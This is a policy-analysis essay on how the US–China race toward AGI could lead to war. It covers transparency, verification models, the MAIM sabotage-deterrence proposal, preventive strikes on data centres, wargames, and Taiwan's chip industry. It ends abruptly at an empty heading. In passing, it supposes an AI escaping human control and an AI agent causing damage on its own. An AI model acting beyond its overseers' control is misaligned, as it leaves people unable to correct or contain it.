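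In the missile gap of 1957 to 1961, secrecy made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. After it launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it was also far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 it had photographs from the first American spy satellites and had lowered its estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four. As Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* notes, the United States had been ahead all along, but fear of falling behind had already driven it to build more missiles.

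Satellites ended the American panic, but they also exposed Soviet weakness. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was far superior in nuclear weapons, and Khrushchev could no longer bluff. Many historians think he put missiles in Cuba the next year partly to make up for that weakness, so the information that reassured Americans also helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

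Iraq is the clearest case of a preventive war against a weapons programme that didn't exist. *What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) argues that the United States invaded mainly because it couldn't rule out a hidden nuclear programme. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration trusted its intelligence agencies less and worried that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the government should treat even a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe as a certainty, a threshold so low that 99 out of 100 attacks could be mistakes. In September 2002 Saddam Hussein agreed to let inspectors in for the first time in nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous.

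Saddam refused to acknowledge that Iraq had dismantled its nuclear programme, perhaps because he wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to stay unsure whether it had. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq also obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was a problem of information. The political scientist David Lake, whose view Debs and Monteiro reject, blames self-deception, saying that Washington ignored evidence that the Iraqi programme had ended and Saddam didn't take American threats seriously enough. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) describes a wider dispute, in which some scholars see the war as an understandable mistake in the frightened months after September 11 and others think motives besides security mattered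 more. Debs and Monteiro explain convincingly why Iraq couldn't easily prove its innocence. But if Lake is even partly right, better inspections might not have prevented the war. Better inspections of AI programmes might not prevent one either if a government had already made up its mind about its rival.

### When openness helps

Openness reduces the danger when a government's fears are exaggerated. If Beijing suspected that the United States had a secret model three years ahead of anything public, when the real lead was seven months, Washington would benefit from revealing that. But if Beijing thought the race was close when an American laboratory was in fact about to pull far ahead, revealing this could create the fear of decline that leads to preventive war. A country that thinks it might win the race has less reason to attack than one that knows it will lose. *Arms Diffusion and War*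 (Bas and Coe, 2012) finds that when neither side has a new weapon, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it than the other.

Secrecy can also keep the peace for a while. The first Soviet bomb came about four years before Washington expected it, so Washington never felt it had a deadline for attacking. A secret AI project could avoid provoking an attack in the same way, but it would have to stay secret until it was finished. Partial secrecy may be the worst outcome, because the rival would know that a project existed but not how far it had progressed.

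Test results show how capable a model is without showing where to attack it, while details of a data centre's power supply and defences mostly help an attacker. Since rivals can already find the large data centres, it would make sense for the two governments to start by sharing test results.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps fears the ambiguous period before AGI more than AGI itself, because the longer states guess at each other's progress, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She therefore argues that moving quickly toward AGI could be safer than moving slowly, provided governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the scale of training and other signs. She also hopes AGI would help by predicting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, so that both sides worked from similar forecasts. She accepts that governments might trust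 such a system too much and that its errors could lead to escalation.

Brundage thinks the danger comes from the speed of AI progress itself. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and he says companies are already cutting corners on safety. The three leading American laboratories all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military talks, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. With so little time, a government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack on incomplete information.

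Kreps is right that uncertainty is dangerous, but her main historical example doesn't support her conclusion about speed. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and capabilities. All of them came after the first atomic bomb, so the weapon's arrival didn't end the uncertainty. Satellites, hotlines and treaties reduced it, but that took decades.

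Faster progress also makes each month of secrecy matter more. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects, a secret seven-month lead would be worth about six years of ordinary progress. The ambiguous period would be shorter, but a mistake during it could do far more harm. Most of the benefit in Kreps's argument comes from transparency, which governments could also have if AI progressed more slowly.

Her argument also depends on how far away AGI is. She assumed it would take 15 to 30 years, and that many years of suspicious rivalry would be a good reason to hurry. If AGI is only a few years away, as many researchers now expect, hurrying would remove little ambiguity, and there is little time to set up the monitoring she relies on.

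### Whether the two countries could check an agreement

Coe and Vaynman think states rarely agree to limit arms partly because inspections can reveal too much. An agreement works only if inspectors learn enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat, and often no level of inspection meets both conditions. They consider the usual explanation, that states expect each other to cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

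They begin with a deal that has no inspectors, in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites. The deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of cheating for one period, λ is the chance that the cheating succeeds in that period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is what the cheater gains by becoming stronger, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is also the most the other side could offer as a reward for complying. As before, δ is the discount factor. The left side is the reward a cheater risks losing, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

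Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.1 and S is 1. If the gain from cheating, G, is 3, the deal holds only if the chance of detection is at least 36 percent. If G is 5, the chance must be at least 86 percent, and if G is 6, even certain detection isn't enough. An agreement is therefore harder to keep when leaders expect AI to be more decisive. But leaders would also value the agreement more if they thought racing could lead to war or to an AI nobody could control, and a larger S can offset a larger G.

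History suggests that states prefer limits they can check from outside. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might reveal its military weaknesses, while France wanted them so it could watch Germany. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

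Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. It examines how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies, and how widely each is used by armies and across the economy.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited monitoring |
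| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Catching cheating there would require inspections close enough to expose too many other secrets. In their later essay for Kreps and colleagues, they put AI in this corner.

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy, which would make it one of the easier things to verify. That could be true of a secret, isolated government project, but it is a poor description of the leading American projects today, where companies train their most advanced models for paying customers. If the next commercial model might also start an intelligence explosion, inspectors would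 have to examine the whole industry.

One way round the dead zone would be to make military AI easier to recognise. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree to use distinctive hardware, watermarks or safety protocols for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets. But a government could cheat by running an unmarked commercial model, so the scheme would need a way to detect this.

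Brundage would start by having governments track chips from the few factories that make them to the data centres that use them, in a system modelled partly on nuclear inspections. This will get harder if China builds a separate supply chain, but advanced chip factories are so expensive that they should remain visible. Counting chips wouldn't show how they were being used, so independent auditors would also have to check the AI systems themselves, ideally by methods that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else. Those methods need much more research before rival powers could rely on them.

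In the meantime he suggests smaller steps, such as joint research on safety, visits to laboratories and advance notice of major new models. Kreps points out that even these carry a risk, because a country that opens up alone may fall behind. Advance notice seems the easiest place to start. It reveals little that the rival wouldn't learn within weeks anyway, and a sudden jump in capability would cause less alarm if the other government knew about it beforehand.

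## Sabotage and strikes on AI projects, and how they could escalate

A government could try to sabotage a rival's AI project without starting a war if it can see the project and fears it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have brought devastating retaliation.

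### The MAIM proposal

If a country builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, its rivals are at its mercy. If it loses control, the AI itself could threaten everyone. Rivals have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they could do so, because AI development depends on expensive, exposed sites that take a long time to replace. Attacks could range from covert interference with a training run to missile strikes on data centres. A government that expects such an attack has less reason to race, so the leading powers would develop AI more slowly and on terms they could all accept.

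Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is easy enough that the threat exists even if nobody announces it. They also want governments to strengthen the threat by improving their ability to carry out sabotage, telling rivals what the steps of escalation would be, and planning ahead.

Neither government shows much sign of seeing its position this way yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr finds that American officials assume they can stay ahead and that Chinese experts don't expect a moment of severe disadvantage. Supporters of MAIM could answer that no country has yet made the kind of bid that would provoke sabotage, but that would make MAIM a prediction about a situation that hasn't arisen.

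In his IAPS review of the debate, Oscar Delaney divides that prediction into three steps, assuming that the United States is in the lead.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

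Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as intended. The same numbers give 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about a 17 percent chance, that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. This dangerous outcome is therefore about two thirds as likely as MAIM working. It need not lead to war, since many of the attacks Delaney considers fall far short of one, and Washington could continue its work in better protected sites without hitting back.

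### What the threat would need in order to deter

A threat of sabotage can deter only if the rival's progress is visible, both sides know roughly what would trigger an attack, the attack would work, and the attacker would carry it out. Retaliation also has to stay limited, or the resulting conflict could be worse than the AI race.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney is more optimistic, because American companies' security is probably too weak to stop China from following their work. Anyone who wants MAIM to succeed therefore has a reason to want AI companies to avoid the strongest security, so that rivals can see what they are doing and cyberattacks can get through. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and weak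 security makes theft easier for everyone.

Deciding what should trigger an attack is even harder. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that a confrontation over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules would be far less clear. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment that calls for an attack. A country could also add computing power gradually so that no single step seemed worth a crisis.

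In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer their critics by focusing on one danger, which they call an intelligence recursion: AI research done entirely by AI, rather than by people with AI's help as it is today. Wildeford and Delaney had doubted that a country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion is the most plausible way to gain one. A recursion is a clearer trigger than "superintelligence", but a laboratory could go from 90 to 99 percent automated without any change visible to a satellite.

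Delaney points out that vague limits can still deter. NATO hasn't specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member country shot it down, and Russia is more cautious as a result. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot who has strayed can turn round within minutes, while a government that has gone too far in AI research may not know it and would struggle to prove that it had gone back.

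*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces the idea of enforcement by force to a 2023 TIME article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Both his plan and MAIM assume that outsiders can detect when a project reaches some level of progress, and that stopping it there would prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM lacks the treaty that would define this limit under Yudkowsky's moratorium, so each government would have to guess where its rival had drawn it.

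### How much time an attack would gain

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't settle whether sabotage would achieve much. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an online post describing a quantitative model, tries to estimate the effect of physical attacks. The model projects each country's computing power and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed for superintelligence. To simulate an attack, it removes some of the computing power and recalculates when superintelligence would be reached.

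Destroying even 90 percent of a country's AI computing power has little lasting effect if its suppliers can keep delivering chips. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and is on course to have 300 in a year. An attack that destroys 90 units leaves it with 10, but the 200 new units still arrive, so after a year it has 210. If its computing power would otherwise have grown at a constant percentage rate, it is then only about four months behind schedule.

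In the model, the peak delay from attacking chip production is nearly ten times as long. But these attacks work best early, when there is the least evidence that drastic action is necessary. By the time AI looks frightening, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. The longest delays come from continuing to destroy new data centres as they open, which amounts to a long war.

In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence gained at most three years of delay. In the earlier bargaining example, keeping half the stake for three more years was worth about 1.2, and each percentage point of nuclear risk counted as a loss of 1. On those numbers, even an attack that gained the full three years would be justified only if it raised the chance of nuclear war by no more than about one percentage point.

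The defender can also recover by taking over the chips that survive. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of them to its leading AI project, which nearly cancels the effect of a large attack. Suppose the project had 20 of the country's 100 units of computing power beforehand. If an attack destroys half the total, the project ends up with 45 units, more than twice what it started with. An attacker would have to destroy about 78 percent of the country's computing power to leave the project with no more than it had before.

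In the model, the defender spends whatever it takes to keep building. Private investors might not want to finance a new data centre after a rival had bombed the last one, so the real delays could be longer. The model also leaves out cyberattacks, which a government would probably try before other forms of sabotage. The case for MAIM depends most on a comparable estimate for cyberattacks, but nobody seems to have one.

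### Whether the threat is believable

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the model in *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, an attacker would have to hit fewer targets, but still several dozen. The paper finds that an American attack would be very difficult, and that a Chinese attack would be almost infeasible because the United States has far more data centres and China's forces are less able to reach them. China would also damage its own supply of chips if it attacked the factories that serve American companies.

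That is a serious problem for MAIM, because China is currently the country with something to deter. The United States is better able to attack Chinese AI projects than China is to attack American ones, but it has less reason to as long as it stays ahead.

The threat of attack could also speed up a race. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack, which would give it a reason to hurry. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, which was stable because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so striking first was pointless. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first and to watch each other for a danger point that nobody can define.

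### How sabotage could turn into a war

Delaney ranks China's options from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through killing researchers and conventional missile strikes, to nuclear attacks. China is much less likely to choose each option than the one before it. Delaney thinks China would start with the mildest, which would show Washington how serious it was and leave time to negotiate. This seems right about the first attack, because the two countries already spy on and hack each other, and one more intrusion might not bring a military response.

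The later attacks are more worrying. A cyberattack reveals the flaw it used, which the victim then fixes. After a few such incidents, companies would probably isolate their most important systems and screen their staff more carefully. These precautions would leave the attacker with fewer mild options and keep out its spies, so it would know less about the project it feared. If it still believed it was about to lose everything, it might turn to physical attacks when its intelligence was worst.

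The victim might also wrongly blame the rival government for damage caused by criminals or by an AI agent acting on its own. It could mistake an attack meant only to delay an AI project for the start of a general war. A conventional missile flying towards the American mainland might look like a nuclear one until it landed.

Delaney adds that attacks on AI projects would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. American officials reasoned similarly in 1964, when they decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear programme but kept the option in case of war. A strike on a data centre may therefore be more likely as an escalation of an existing war than as the start of one.

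Whether to encourage MAIM depends on what would happen without it. Suppose someone thinks an unrestrained race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that slower development under MAIM has a 10 percent chance of ending that way. That person should accept MAIM if its chance of causing a nuclear war is less than about 22 percent. For someone who puts the danger of the race at 12 percent, the limit falls to about 2 percent. People who disagree about MAIM often disagree mainly about how dangerous superintelligence is.

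### The proposal to consider striking Chinese data centres

In August 2026 the idea of attacking a rival's AI reached mainstream policy debate in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommends that the US government hold an exercise on when and how it might prevent a Chinese AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wanted officials to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including preventive strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese models. A week later he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

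Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If China got AGI first, he wanted the United States to be ready to copy or steal it. The headlines were blunter than his proposal. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, was accurate but incomplete. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, described the proposal as a plan to "simply bomb" the data centres.

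William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of what they might do in the future. The Chinese news site Guancha prominently reported this charge, along with the complaint that the proposal used a technology that doesn't exist yet as a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure.

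Stokes's own analysis gives another reason for doubt. CNAS argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If that is right, Washington would have time to respond after a Chinese breakthrough, and the case for a preventive strike would mostly disappear. The scenario is also remote at present, because it requires China to overtake the United States by surprise with a fraction of the computing power.

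An exercise like the one Stokes recommends would not necessarily make an attack more likely. The American studies of China's nuclear programme in 1964 found good reasons not to attack it. Discussing the idea publicly is riskier, because Chinese planners can't be sure how closely a former official's ideas match the government's. It gives them a reason to scatter and hide their data centres, which would make Chinese AI harder to monitor.

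### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already come under attack in a war. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

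The attacks show that a much weaker country can damage a data centre with drones. Brookings adds that stronger buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones.

Iran's attack on Amazon's facilities is much weaker evidence about a US–China crisis. The war had already started, so nobody can tell how Washington would have reacted to the same attack in peacetime. Iran has no nuclear weapons, it didn't hit American soil, and it wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI. The facilities were also part of a general cloud service, and damaging three of them had no obvious effect on American AI research.

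Attacking American AI projects could become less risky for China, or a country friendly to it, if an important part of American AI development moved to the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build data centres for the most advanced AI in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A rival might expect a weaker American response to an attack there than to one in Texas.

### Exercises and models

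RAND has run exercises to see how American officials might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reports that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for help. Someone plays the national security adviser, and the group discusses its options and recommends a response to the president.

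The participants' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed that the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Many wanted a way to find out quickly whether getting AGI first would really bring a lasting advantage.

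These results support Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI matter more than the technology itself, but they can't show how likely a strike is. Even if no group in six runs had recommended one, the true rate of such recommendations could be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The participants also advised only one government, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond, and they faced no consequences if their advice was wrong.

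Mathematical models include both sides but simplify them drastically. Root starts with a game in which the United States and China each choose, once, whether to cooperate or to sabotage the other. Their combined growth would be highest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each country gets 10 if neither sabotages the other and 4 if both do. If only one does, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. Sabotage then gains a country 2 whatever its rival does, so both choose it and end up with 4 instead of 10.

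In textbook versions of this game, repetition can make cooperation possible. With these numbers, if each country would answer any sabotage with permanent sabotage of its own, neither gains by sabotaging the other as long as the chance of another round is at least 25 percent. But Root finds that repetition makes the race to AGI less stable, as do the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. Repetition may have this effect because a country that won decisively could prevent any later round, so its victim could never retaliate.

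The result depends on the payoffs, however. Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for each country. If an act of sabotage raised the chance of such a war by more than 2 percentage points, the expected loss would outweigh the gain of 2, and each country would do better to refrain whatever its rival did. The game shows why rivals might sabotage each other, but it can't show that the United States and China will, because nobody knows their real payoffs.

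Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a different decision, in which two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI. Both race when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of rushing. When the risks are larger, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Because neither country in the model can attack the other, and the loser still benefits from the winner's AGI, the model can explain why two wary countries would race but not why one would bomb the other.

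### Preventing an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller identifies three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project: protecting it, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring the rival that it has no need to attack.

Protection, reassurance and threats of retaliation can be compared in one calculation. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the leading country would abuse its AI, a 60 percent chance that an attack would prevent this, and that it would lose 4 if the abuse happened. An attack is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 4, or 1.2, to the rival. If it expects to lose only 1 from retaliation, it attacks. Protection that cuts the attack's chance of success to 20 percent reduces its value to 0.4. Reassurance that halves the fear of abuse reduces it to 0.6. A threat that raises the expected loss from retaliation above 1.2 would also prevent the attack. Protection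 and reassurance together reduce the value to 0.2, so neither has to be perfect.

Threatening retaliation is the most familiar way to deter attacks. It suits open attacks, such as missile strikes, better than hidden ones, because a government that corrupts a training run may never be identified, and a threat to punish an unknown attacker has little effect. A country that threatens very severe retaliation could also later have to choose between going to war over a damaged data centre and losing credibility.

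The commitment problem makes reassurance difficult. Mazarr suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that Washington also show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, but he admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that promises would help much, writing in AI Frontiers that American assurances about superintelligence would not comfort Russia, for example. Delaney discusses a more ambitious idea: the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block the creation of any AI without the same rule. Washington may be unwilling to accept such limits, and Beijing would need a way to verify them.

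In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller proposed AGI Rideout, a strategy centred on protection. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack is to absorb it and still be able to respond. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against whatever an enemy's AI might make possible. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops, even if China gets AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A country also has much less reason to attack the leader if it expects to survive coming second.

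Protecting data centres from sabotage is more attractive than MAIM because it doesn't require anyone to judge correctly, in a crisis, when to start bombing. But if American data centres were impossible to sabotage, China would lose its main means of slowing an American bid for dominance. Protection would be less alarming if both countries had it. During the Cold War, each superpower was safer once the other's nuclear forces could survive an attack, because neither had to fire first for fear of losing its own. Similarly, the United States could benefit if Chinese data centres were also hard to destroy, though few American officials would want to argue for that.

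## Taiwan, chips and export controls

Most of the supply of new advanced chips comes from Taiwan, an island that China claims and the United States arms, so protecting data centres does not protect that supply.

### A dispute older than AI

Taiwan would be the most likely place for a US–China war even without AI. The losing side in the Chinese civil war retreated there in 1949, and the Communist Party has vowed to take the island ever since. The two sides fought over small islands near the Chinese coast in 1954–55 and again in 1958, when Taiwan mainly exported sugar and rice. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan. American law commits the government to helping Taiwan defend itself, but the government doesn't say whether American forces would fight.

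China also has disputes with Japan and the Philippines over uninhabited islands and reefs, and the United States has promised by treaty to defend both countries. But Beijing cares much less about these disputes than about Taiwan, and forecasters attribute nearly all the risk to Taiwan.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Xi Jinping has tied his personal legacy to bringing Taiwan under Communist Party rule and wants the island regardless of its economic value. The article concludes that AI has increased Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. If so, AI may affect how the United States would respond to an attack more than it affects whether China wants to attack.

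### Who makes the advanced chips

In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated each country's share of the capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, which AI depends on.

| | 2022 | 2032 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 69% | 47% |
| South Korea | 31% | 9% |
| United States | 0% | 28% |
| China | 0% | 2% |

Taiwan's share of AI chips is higher than its share of all advanced chips, because the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the chips that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI. It also makes OpenAI's first custom chip. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, and in 2025 it said about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity would eventually be there. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029.

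The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that chip production will move out of Taiwan soon enough to matter, because of shortages of labour and water. David Feith, a former White House official, pointed to factory permits as another obstacle (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). New chip plants alone wouldn't end the dependence on Taiwan. For example, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners there.

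China's best chipmaker, SMIC, is several years behind TSMC, mainly because it can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese output has grown since, but China still can't replace the chips TSMC could sell it.

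### What a war would be like

The best-known public wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The game is set in 2026 and uses rules based on historical data and military research to decide the results of combat. CSIS ran it 24 times with different assumptions. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan prevented China from conquering the island, but China won when Taiwan fought alone.

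Victory came with heavy losses. In a typical run, about 3,200 Americans and 10,000 Chinese died in three weeks of fighting, and the United States lost two aircraft carriers. The American deaths alone are more than three times the usual threshold for classifying a conflict as a war. The United States also used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week, so its chances of winning depend partly on stocks that take years to rebuild.

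CSIS and researchers from MIT later ran a war game about nuclear escalation. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese team was losing, because defeat might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Making a Chinese defeat more certain would make China less likely to invade Taiwan, but more likely to escalate if it did.

In 2025 CSIS ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and in these games its natural gas ran out after about ten days. A blockade could therefore shut down the chip plants without damaging them, by cutting off their electricity, and Beijing could offer to let them restart in return for concessions. If AI makes Taiwan's chips more valuable to the United States, it strengthens this threat in particular.

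Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of annual output. It put the first-year loss at 40 percent of output for Taiwan, 16.7 percent for China and 6.7 percent for the United States. A blockade without a war would cost the world about 5 percent of output. Much of the damage would come from the loss of chips. American growth has depended more on AI investment since then, so the American figure is probably too low now.

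None of these studies shows how AI competition affects the chance of war. The games begin after China has decided to attack, and CSIS didn't compare a world with an AI race to one without. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials had played out the American and Chinese sides of an AI race in the White House Situation Room. Those exercises might be more informative, but their details are classified.

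### Whether the chip plants deter an attack

Many people in Taiwan call the chip industry a "silicon shield", meaning that its destruction would do more harm than either China or the United States could accept. Others worry that the industry makes the island more tempting to seize.

*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from China only because TSMC depends on other countries. If TSMC could make chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, China could seize the plants and jump to the front of the industry. But TSMC needs circuit-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, speciality chemicals from Japan, and design software from the United States and elsewhere. If China seized the plants, it couldn't maintain or supply the machines inside. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the most advanced machines remotely. Russia, by contrast,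 could hope to keep using the farmland and gas it captured in Ukraine.

This is a good argument against invading to capture the plants, but few people think China would invade for that reason. A government that wants Taiwan for national reasons might accept losing the plants. Deterrence also depends on how much China has left to lose. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so a threat to withhold them after an invasion adds nothing. China still buys older machines and ordinary chips, and losing access to those would hurt it.

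A different danger is that China might want to stop the plants from supplying the United States. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't. A war that began this way would be a war over AI in the full sense. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to end in war, but they cite Triolo, so the two shouldn't count as independent support.

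Taiwan would be a tempting target for such an attack. In the earlier sabotage example, a country that lost 90 percent of its computing power still had 210 units a year later, because new chips kept arriving. If the attacker had instead stopped Taiwan's exports, and Taiwan supplied 90 percent of the country's new chips, the country would have had only 120 units after a year, its original 100 plus 20 new ones. It would also have kept falling further behind its plans until production restarted.

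As with other attacks on chip production, China would have to act early, before American companies had enough chips to reach AGI. Chinese leaders don't currently seem to think an American lead would be intolerable, so this route to war looks unlikely. It would become much more plausible if they changed their minds while American companies still needed several more years of Taiwanese chips to reach AGI.

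### What export controls do to the risk

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Supporters want to keep the American lead in a technology that could have great military value. If the controls work, China will be weaker in a future crisis and perhaps less willing to risk one. China's shortage of chips suggests the controls have had an effect, though its companies have still produced models only months behind the best American ones.

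Triolo thinks the controls have failed to stop Chinese AI and have made conflict more likely. They could raise the risk by keeping China from buying TSMC's best chips, so that China would lose less if the company stopped production.

But the effect on China's overall costs is probably small. Suppose that losing access to Taiwan's AI chips would once have accounted for one percentage point of the 16.7 percent loss that Bloomberg Economics expects China to suffer in a war. If export controls had already cut off those chips, the loss from war would be 15.7 percent. A government willing to accept that loss is unlikely to have been deterred by a loss of 16.7 percent.

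The controls may matter more for what they lead Beijing to expect. Pham and Scholten cite Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that depends on imports and expects to lose them has a reason to fight before it gets weaker. American controls on even one product could persuade Chinese leaders that Washington means to hold back their whole economy.

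Beijing is also choosing to depend less on Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a Chinese proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. The Council takes this as a sign that China doesn't want Taiwan for its chip plants, which seems right. But the policy would also leave China with less to lose if a war destroyed those plants.

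### The American oil embargo on Japan

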